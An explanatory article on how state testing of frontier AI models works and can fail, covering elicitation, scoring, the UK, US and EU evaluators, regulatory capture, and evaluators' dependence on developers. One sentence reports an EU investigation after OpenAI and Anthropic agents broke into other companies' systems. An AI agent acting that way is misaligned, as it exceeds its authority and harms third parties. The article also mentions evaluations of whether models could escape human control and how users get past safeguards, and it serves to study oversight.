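# How government testing of AI models can fail: industry capture, weak capacity, political control and misread results

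## How governments test AI models

State evaluation of AI is the testing of AI models by a government body or by experts working under its direction. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, run their own safety tests. Since 2023 several governments have set up state evaluators to test the same models separately. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and whether it could escape the control of the people who run it. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back.

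### From model to decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and a government evaluator wants to know whether it would help criminals break into computer networks. The evaluator first needs access to the model. The most limited kind is an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator send text to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. The most extensive is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets the evaluator run the model on its own machines, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Between the two, a developer may offer a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse dangerous requests. This version is important for the question about criminals because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time, not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

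"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test, so evaluators have to choose narrower questions. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, divides cyber ability into vulnerability research (finding flaws in software), exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and the automation of whole cyber workflows. A testable question might be whether a model, working alone, can write a working exploit for a program with a known flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute also studies how well safeguards prevent misuse and how reliably AI systems behave as intended. These questions need separate tests because a very capable model can still be well guarded, and a test of ability does not measure its safeguards.

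The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. The evaluator gives the model instructions, tools such as a command line on an isolated computer, and a program that feeds the outcome of each action back to it, then lets it try more than once. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of success and fifty give 92 per cent. An attacker who can make fifty attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has the 92 per cent chance. Poor elicitation therefore makes a model look weaker than it is. Overestimating a model's ability is less common, because instructions cannot draw out an ability the model lacks unless they give away part of the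 answer.

Evaluators can score some hacking tests automatically. They hide a string of characters on the target machine, and the model passes if it reports the string, which it should be able to read only after breaking in. Open questions, such as those about laboratory methods, need a grader, either a human expert or a second language model with a marking guide. The US centre, now called CAISI, lists the reliability of automated graders among its research topics. A pass or fail result can mislead. A model that passed may have found the string through a fault in the test set-up, and one that failed may have completed nine steps out of ten. Evaluators look for faulty passes by reading the records of the attempts, and CAISI is designing ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks.

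Suppose the model solves 30 tasks out of 100. The evaluator then has to interpret what that score shows about the world outside the test. Chance alone gives the score a 95 per cent confidence interval of about nine percentage points on either side, and even this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work that real attackers do. CAISSI checks tests for statistical validity, which concerns margins of this sort. It also checks whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether its scores predict what happens outside the test (predictive validity). The evaluator also needs to compare the score with that of an earlier model, a human professional, or a group of people attempting the same tasks without AI. A study that compares people with and without a model's help is called an uplift study.

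The evaluator then reports its results, whether privately to the developer, in a briefing to ministers, in a full published paper, or in some combination of these with different levels of detail. CAISI writes reports, briefings and memos for other parts of the US government and has published some work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Someone must then decide what to do, and the people who ran the test often have no vote in that decision. The developer may release the model as planned, strengthen its safeguards, limit who can use it, or wait. A government may warn the operators of vulnerable networks, or intervene where the law allows.

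### The state evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, publishes much of its testing software, and funds outside research into remedies. It gets access to unreleased models through what it calls "close collaborations" with AI companies, which also let it see how they develop their models and support their safety decisions. In describing its own work, the institute mentions no power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. Its influence comes from advising developers and ministers, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

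The American counterpart has had three names. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The centre has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency.

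CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements with it in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The government also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover tests before and after release. The centre's teams work on models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and on comparisons between American and foreign models. The centre also develops voluntary standards.

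In June 2026, a second American agency gained a role in testing AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, put the NSA in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also asks developers to give the government 30 days with new models before other trusted partners receive them. It does not create a licensing system, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. The NSA's remit under this process is narrower than CAISI's because it covers cyber abilities but not chemistry or biology.

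The EU's AI Office is a different kind of body because it enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act gives developers the first duty to test. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), and report serious incidents.

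Article 91 of the Act then lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Office test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the test raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

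A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses a request for access, or ignores a requested measure, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an EU evaluation would work in practice. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access and a time limit. Access may extend to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and may match what the developer's own employees have. The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions. When the Commission picks outside experts, it must check their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. If there is an urgent risk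 of serious damage and a first look suggests a breach of the Act, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, when Article 92 began to apply, according to *Article 92*, a page in the online edition of the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The implementing regulation followed on 10 August. The timing caused some confusion because a large amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement against providers of general-purpose models would begin, while certain rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those in regulated products, would wait until December 2027 or August 2028.

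The Omnibus did not change the power to evaluate models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion, shows no substantive change to Articles 91 and 92, and the Commission's consolidated text marks none in Article 93. The Omnibus did widen the Office's responsibility for AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) extends the Office's exclusive supervision to systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

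The Office started with the milder of its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in such cases.

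### Consent and compulsion

Of the four bodies, only the AI Office can compel a developer to hand over a model for testing. It is also the only one that works within an institution that can order action on the result under the same law. UK AISI, CAISI and the NSA's process rely on voluntary access, which developers may refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns that the NSA's process could have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Bills before Congress would make some pre-deployment tests compulsory.

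The US government has other ways to act, even though its testing bodies lack such a power. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, and it treats this as a separate approach from the voluntary scheme in the order. Voluntary agreements also have one advantage over the AI Office's power to compel access, because they routinely give British and American testers new models before release. Article 92 does not provide for such routine access. It gives the Office deeper access, but only once it has one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

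### Testing, regulating and certifying

Testing produces a finding about a model, such as "it wrote working exploits for 30 of 100 flaws", but doesn't determine whether anyone may sell it. Regulating means setting and enforcing binding rules, with or without tests. For example, the Commission doesn't need to test a model before fining its developer for withholding documents. Certifying means confirming that a product meets requirements written in advance, and the maker often needs that confirmation before selling it.

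The EU's AI Office tests models under Article 92 and enforces the AI Act against their developers. Since the Omnibus, it is also responsible for certifying certain high-risk AI systems under its supervision when the Act requires an outside assessment before sale. The Commission delegates that work to notified bodies, organisations officially designated to assess products, and the maker pays their fees. This scheme covers systems built for particular high-risk uses, not frontier models as such. UK AISI and CAISI only test and advise. When a developer announces that a government institute has tested its new model, this means that a test took place, not that the government approved the model.

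### Where the failures enter

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads a public body to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. It can occur when an evaluator needs a developer's goodwill to obtain the model, and again when the evaluator chooses its questions or words its report. An evaluator lacks capacity when it has too little staff, skill, access, computing power or time for the task, which mainly harms elicitation and scoring. Lack of money usually weakens testing by reducing capacity, since an evaluator with fewer staff and less computing power runs fewer tasks and attempts and uses older tests.

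Politicisation means bending an evaluator's staffing, methods, findings or publication to serve those in power. It can affect the choice of question, the interpretation and the report, although a government may lawfully tell its evaluator which risks to study first. Secrecy occurs at the reporting step, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the earlier work, because they cannot see the method. Misreading can occur when the evaluator interprets the results or after it delivers the report, even if nothing else has gone wrong. For example, a minister, journalist or developer may take a sound finding that a model failed one set of tasks as proof that the model is safe.

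## What regulatory capture is and how to tell it from cooperation

Government evaluators depend on developers for the models, and often for engineers to explain how to run them. A critic may see this contact as capture, while the officials involved see it as ordinary cooperation. Telling the two apart requires a definition of capture that excludes some close relationships between government and industry, and scholars took about forty years to produce one.

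### From Stigler's theory to a standard of proof

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and gets most of the benefit. This challenged a view that is still common, that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can give an industry money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or help to fix prices. Established firms usually prefer protection from rivals to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. The US airline regulator, for example, had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

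Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly on short journeys, so if the railways had influence, states with short rail hauls should have had stricter limits, and they did. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The result fits the theory, but it is only a correlation between what groups wanted and what they got, and for most states it includes no record of what the railways did.

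Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. Almost every rule makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them, as the economist Roger Noll had warned. Documents can mislead too. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the young Interstate Commerce Commission, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

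Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's because the industry deliberately makes it do so. They say anyone who alleges capture should first set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, then show that policy shifted in this way and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, and neither is showing that it benefited, since the benefit may come from coincidence, error or a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common.

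UK AISI and CAISI make no binding rules, but developers might capture their testing by influencing which models and abilities the evaluators test, how hard they try, and what they tell the public. To demonstrate capture, a critic would have to describe what testing in the public interest looks like, then show that the evaluator moved away from it and that developers pushed for the change.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter give a formula for telling weak capture from strong. Let *B* be the benefits of a policy, *K* its costs and *C* the loss that capture causes. Ignoring a minimum margin they also allow for, capture is weak while *B* − *K* − *C* is above zero and strong once it falls below. Suppose a testing programme has public benefits worth 10 and costs of 4. If developers' influence destroys 3, the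 public still gains 3, and the sensible response is to repair the programme. If it destroys 8, the public would be better off without the programme. Testing could do that much harm if a lenient report gave ministers false confidence and they dropped other precautions. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

Stigler mainly had in mind entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. Firms can also get rules weakened or persuade officials not to enforce them. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it is probably now the more common kind.

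### Capture without payment

Officials may come to serve an industry without anyone paying them or promising them a job. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture. Kwak wanted to explain why American bank regulators had given banks what they wanted for most of the two decades before the crash of 2007–2008. Self-interest seemed to be only part of the reason, because the banks had also convinced the regulators that looser rules were good for the public. Others disputed that claim at the time, so Kwak asked why the regulators had been so easy to persuade.

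Kwak's explanation is that people tend to trust members of their own group, defer to those of higher status and adopt the views of people they know. These effects appear even when the group or the status means very little. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. Kwak also describes a visit by officials from a new consumer protection agency to a large bank. The bank's own government supervisor was in the room, and answered "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who took the supervisor for one of the visitors.

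In cultural capture, unlike bribery, the official expects nothing in return for favoring the industry. This makes it harder to tell from honest persuasion, since the official may have good arguments for the industry's view. But a captured official would have found the same arguments less convincing from a stranger.

Kwak and the book's editors, Carpenter and Moss, disagree about how much of this to call capture. The editors apply their usual standard, which requires that firms set out to shape the official's outlook and that this harmed the public. Kwak also considers cases where the industry's view is a reasonable reading of the public interest and social ties lead the official to favour it. Under the editors' stricter standard, an evaluator whose staff come to favour developers' views through friendship alone has a problem, but developers have not captured it.

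### Fifteen ways to influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the theory of regulatory capture to AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerts on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A developer that persuades an evaluator to use a better test has not captured it, because the outcome doesn't go against the public interest. Nor is it capture when an evaluator misses a danger because its staff lack the skill, since industry influence didn't cause the failure.

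The team drew up a list of mechanisms from the social science literature and from a review of AI governance papers that mention capture. In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, they showed policy experts an early version and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most at the time. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The final list has 15 mechanisms.

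| Type of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload |
| Culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect influence | Influence through academics, private regulators, public relations or the media |

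Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, information management in 9, and influence through the media and status in 7 each. These figures are about AI policy in general. The order would probably differ for a testing body, which deals less with campaign donations and more with technical information.

Information management, the selective sharing or withholding of facts, probably matters most for an evaluator, because the developer usually knows far more about the model and decides what to hand over. Agenda-setting affects which tests are chosen. Several experts complained that companies promote measures of safety or fairness that are poor proxies for the harms people care about, and an evaluator that borrowed a developer's list of dangers could miss those the list leaves out. The revolving door, the movement of staff between industry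 and government, matters because few people have the skills to evaluate models. One expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when that field had few credible leaders outside industry. Status can lead officials to defer to "the builders", as some executives call themselves, on questions where building a model gives no special insight. If governments hand testing to private auditors, industry can influence the auditors too, through close working relationships or their need for business.

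The interviews are better evidence of how influence might work than of whether it has succeeded. When they took place, no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, and most of the experts did not think that American AI policy reflected capture. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had with finance. The sample is also small and leaves out the developers' own account of their actions.

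### What 100 news articles can prove

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They used a list of 27 mechanisms, which they built from earlier research, policy reports and weekly discussions among seven experts. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

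The articles came from two sources. The team drew 25 at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, a collection deliberately chosen to cover regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters. To find them, the team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only the Reuters articles, filtered them by words in the title, chose 181 by hand and sampled 75 of those across the three periods. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a public summary from the lead author's AI Accountability Lab, ties all 100 articles to these events, but only the 75 Reuters articles came from that search.

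Two team members read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which gave 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, showed no mechanism.

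News reports can establish that an official took a job with a developer or that a company campaigned against a bill, but not how common such conduct is, because the count depends heavily on which articles the researchers choose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Much influence also happens in private and goes unreported. The articles also cannot show that any of this conduct changed a policy, and Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure the extent or causes of capture.

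Some of the labels are also broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company can break copyright law without capturing a regulator. A minister who repeats an industry argument may have heard it from a lobbyist or reached it independently. Measured against Wei and colleagues' definition, the 249 instances mostly concern how industry exerts influence and do not establish whether the public was harmed. None of the 27 mechanisms directly concerns model access or test design.

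### Two opposite accusations

Birhane and colleagues accuse the AI industry of corrosive capture. They argue that companies have enough money and influence to undermine the rule of law, and that governments help them by repeating that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the accusation to safety work. They argue that companies present evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) as answers to public concerns while also using them to influence the law against oversight. On this view, even a government test could weaken oversight if a developer cited it as a reason not to pass a binding law.

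If this accusation is right, a captured evaluator would keep testing voluntary, rely on the developers' own tests and schedule its work around their release dates. It would soften or withhold unwelcome findings and rarely recommend delaying a model.

The opposite accusation is entry-barrier capture. Its best-known version is the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which the economist Bruce Yandle devised decades ago to explain why some regulations last. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed them because the bans removed their legal competition. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the theory to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI systems. Yandle allows that Altman's concern may be sincere, but points out that licensing would also give OpenAI a chance to help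 set standards for everyone else. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and does not accuse them of plotting with industry. It argues that fear of AI makes costly rules politically attractive, and that large developers then use their expertise to shape the details. They have a reason to do so because competition is strong and prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Compliance costs hurt small firms most. A $5 million bill would barely affect a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could ruin one with $10 million. The institute would rather leave the job to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standards groups, which would lose business if their assurances proved worthless.

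An evaluator captured in this way would want testing to be required before a model can be sold. It would make the largest developers' existing practices mandatory, resist cheaper tests, and be quicker to find danger in models from start-ups or foreign rivals.

Some evidence would fit either kind of capture. An evaluator that copied its tests from the largest developers might be sparing them harder tests or imposing their costs on everyone else. It is more useful to ask who bears the burden. Under corrosive capture, the large developers would escape it, while under entry-barrier capture it would fall mainly on their rivals. Both could happen at once. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

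Neither accusation has yet met the standard that Carpenter and Moss set. Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States is what one would expect from corrosive capture, but legislators may have had other reasons for not making it compulsory. The entry-barrier accusation relies mostly on motive, and neither UK AISI nor the US order of June 2026 has introduced the licensing system that critics warn of. Only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned effects on competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

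### Hard cases

An official may prefer voluntary agreements to compulsion, as many developers do, because such agreements bring routine early access to models. This is a public-interest argument, and it isn't wrong just because developers like it. Moss and Carpenter describe supporting work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In his account, even regulators who care only about the public may make decisions that favour industry in complex fields, because they need its specialised knowledge, and the public may still do better than it would under a ban or with no regulation. The official's preference would look more suspicious if it continued after developers repeatedly refused access, or if the official had never listened to anyone who disagreed.

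A policy can also suit both the industry and the public. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Scholars later treated it as a classic case of capture because it protected existing stations from competition, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the historical record that broadcasters had put improper pressure on the commission.

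*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that drug safety rules can improve health on balance and still favour large firms, which cope better with the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective. Expensive tests of AI models for biological risk might also favour large developers. To call those tests capture, a critic would need evidence that large developers had pushed for more expensive tests than safety required.

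Sometimes the pressure comes from another part of government. Suppose an intelligence service persuades an evaluator to keep quiet about a model's ability to exploit a software flaw, because the service wants to use the flaw itself. The public may lose, but no company is involved. Wei and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires industry influence. Carpenter and Moss would allow "interest" to replace "industry" in their definition, though their examples are trade unions and activists. Politicisation is a clearer name for this case, or lawful direction if the law permits the instruction, because limits on lobbying or staff moves would not prevent it.

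Research on mine safety gives a practical reason to distinguish political influence from industry influence. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration measurably affected enforcement, beyond the influence of industry. A study of industry influence alone would have missed this effect. The two kinds of influence can also combine. If a developer had asked the intelligence service to intervene, the developer would have influenced the evaluator indirectly.

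### Can the charge be proved false?

A determined critic can explain almost any regulatory decision as capture. The critic can treat strict rules as barriers to entry, weak rules as evidence that industry has corroded regulation, and officials with no financial ties to industry as people who have absorbed its outlook. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". This objection is strongest against cultural capture. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and there is little data on regulators' social lives. Kwak keeps the concept because rules that guard only against bribery leave other kinds of influence unchecked. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't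 show that any particular evaluator has been culturally captured.

Critics can meet the objection by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds. They first need a fixed measure of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims a legislature has written into law. The AI Act could supply those aims for the EU's AI Office, and a published remit could supply them for an evaluator that works by agreement. A critic could then predict, for example, that the evaluator will report fewer serious problems in models from the companies it depends on than in equally capable models from others. Equal numbers would count against capture, but if the evaluator did report fewer, the critic would still have to rule out that those companies' models were safer.

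Contracts and staff records can show that an evaluator depends on a developer. It is harder to show that the developer intentionally exploited this dependence and that the public lost as a result, which usually takes internal correspondence or testimony. A developer that pressed an evaluator to drop a test would probably do so in a private message or meeting, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Without correspondence or testimony, a critic can reasonably claim that there is a risk of capture, but not that capture has occurred.

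## Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

State evaluators get the models they test from developers, along with many of their experienced staff and some of their tests and tools. Each kind of help could soften an evaluator's findings. An evaluator that fears losing access to models may tone down a report or leave out its worst result. A tester who used to work for the developer may accept an explanation that an outsider would question. A company with a stake in the result may build a test that leaves out dangers it would rather not measure.

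An official may write a mild report in good faith, believing that it serves the public best because it keeps the evaluator in a position to find the next flaw.

### The cost of a harsh report

A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an evaluator tests one developer's new model every six months, and each round of access produces public benefits worth *A* = 10. After each test, the evaluator writes either a soft report or a frank one. A soft report keeps access going. A frank and harsh report leads the developer to end access for good with probability *q*. The evaluator values later benefits less, so it multiplies them by a discount factor *d* for each period it has to wait.

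The evaluator risks losing access from the next period onward, which is worth *Ad* + *Ad*² + *Ad*³ + …, or *Ad*/(1 − *d*). The expected loss from a frank report is therefore *qAd*/(1 − *d*). With *A* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, all future access is worth 40. If *q* is 0.25, the expected loss is 10, as much as a round of testing is worth. An evaluator that thinks a frank report would do only 6 units of good will write a soft one instead. It would write the frank one only if *q* fell below 0.15.

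If *d* is 0.9, the evaluator's loss from retaliation rises to 22.5, so an evaluator that plans further ahead has more reason to be lenient. With the original *d*, the loss falls to 2.5 if four developers provide equal shares of the same access and only the one being criticized retaliates. It falls to 2 if a single developer provides all the access but suspends it for only one period.

The game treats *q* as fixed, but the developer chooses whether to retaliate, and retaliation would hurt it too. It would lose skilled testers who find flaws in its products before criminals do. Its statements that a government had tested its models would also be less convincing if people knew that it punished bad results. These are good reasons to expect a low *q*, but *q* is hard to estimate because an evaluator that softens its reports never provokes retaliation. A long record without retaliation could mean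 that developers tolerate bad results or that the evaluator has been softening its reports.

An evaluator can weaken a developer's threats by promising in advance to publish its main findings, whatever they are. The developer then gains nothing by threatening the evaluator, because the evaluator can no longer change the report. But the developer might refuse to provide the model in the first place.

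### How secure British access has been

From the start, UK AISI had trouble getting models to test. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused, because they had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023. Access had improved by October 2025, when Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

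In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

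A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so either American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

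The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the interruption lasted 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

The interruption was reportedly caused by American policy, not by anything UK AISI had written. The episode shows that voluntary access is fragile, but it is not an example of a developer punishing frankness. In the game, the risk of losing access for unrelated reasons gives an evaluator less reason to be soft. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance in each period that a foreign government will end access whatever the evaluator reports. The value of future access then falls from 40 to 15, and the expected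 loss from a harsh report falls from 10 to 3.75. Real officials might react in the opposite way and become more anxious to please after losing access and getting it back.

### Staff from the industry

Several of UK AISI's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. When the government appointed him in 2023 to run the taskforce that became the institute, it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built the kind of models the institute tests.

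Selling their shares removes one motive for testers to be lenient, but they may still trust former colleagues, as Kwak describes bank regulators doing, or hope to go back to a better-paid job. Testers with these ties would have the most influence where a result needs judgement, for example in deciding whether a strange answer was a fluke or whether a developer's proposed fix is good enough. They would have less influence where a program automatically checks whether the model broke into a machine.

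People also move from government to developers. In 2026 Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to a global lobbying role. Clifford intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of which involves AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford remain chair, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping the person out of the decisions it affects.

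ARIA does not test models for the government, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic influenced UK AISI. It does show how small the group of senior people is. Clifford was once the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Leung, who helps to run UK AISI, which tests Anthropic's models, now has that job.

Conflict-of-interest rules usually rely on recusal. American criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect their own financial interests, including shares they own and jobs they are negotiating. Under federal ethics regulations, officials should also stay out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency approves. British civil servants must declare relevant outside interests, and for up to two years after leaving, some need permission to take a new job. The code for board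 members of British public bodies requires them to declare their interests and withdraw from decisions in which they have a financial stake.

These rules work best when a conflict involves money and a decision that officials can identify in advance, such as a research grant to Anthropic. A chair can leave the room for that vote but will still know which research the agency plans to fund next year. The rules also expire, so a tester who left OpenAI two years ago and owns no shares in it can usually examine its models without restriction, even if many friends still work there. Longer bans would cover more of these cases, but they might leave a small institute with nobody both qualified and free to run the test.

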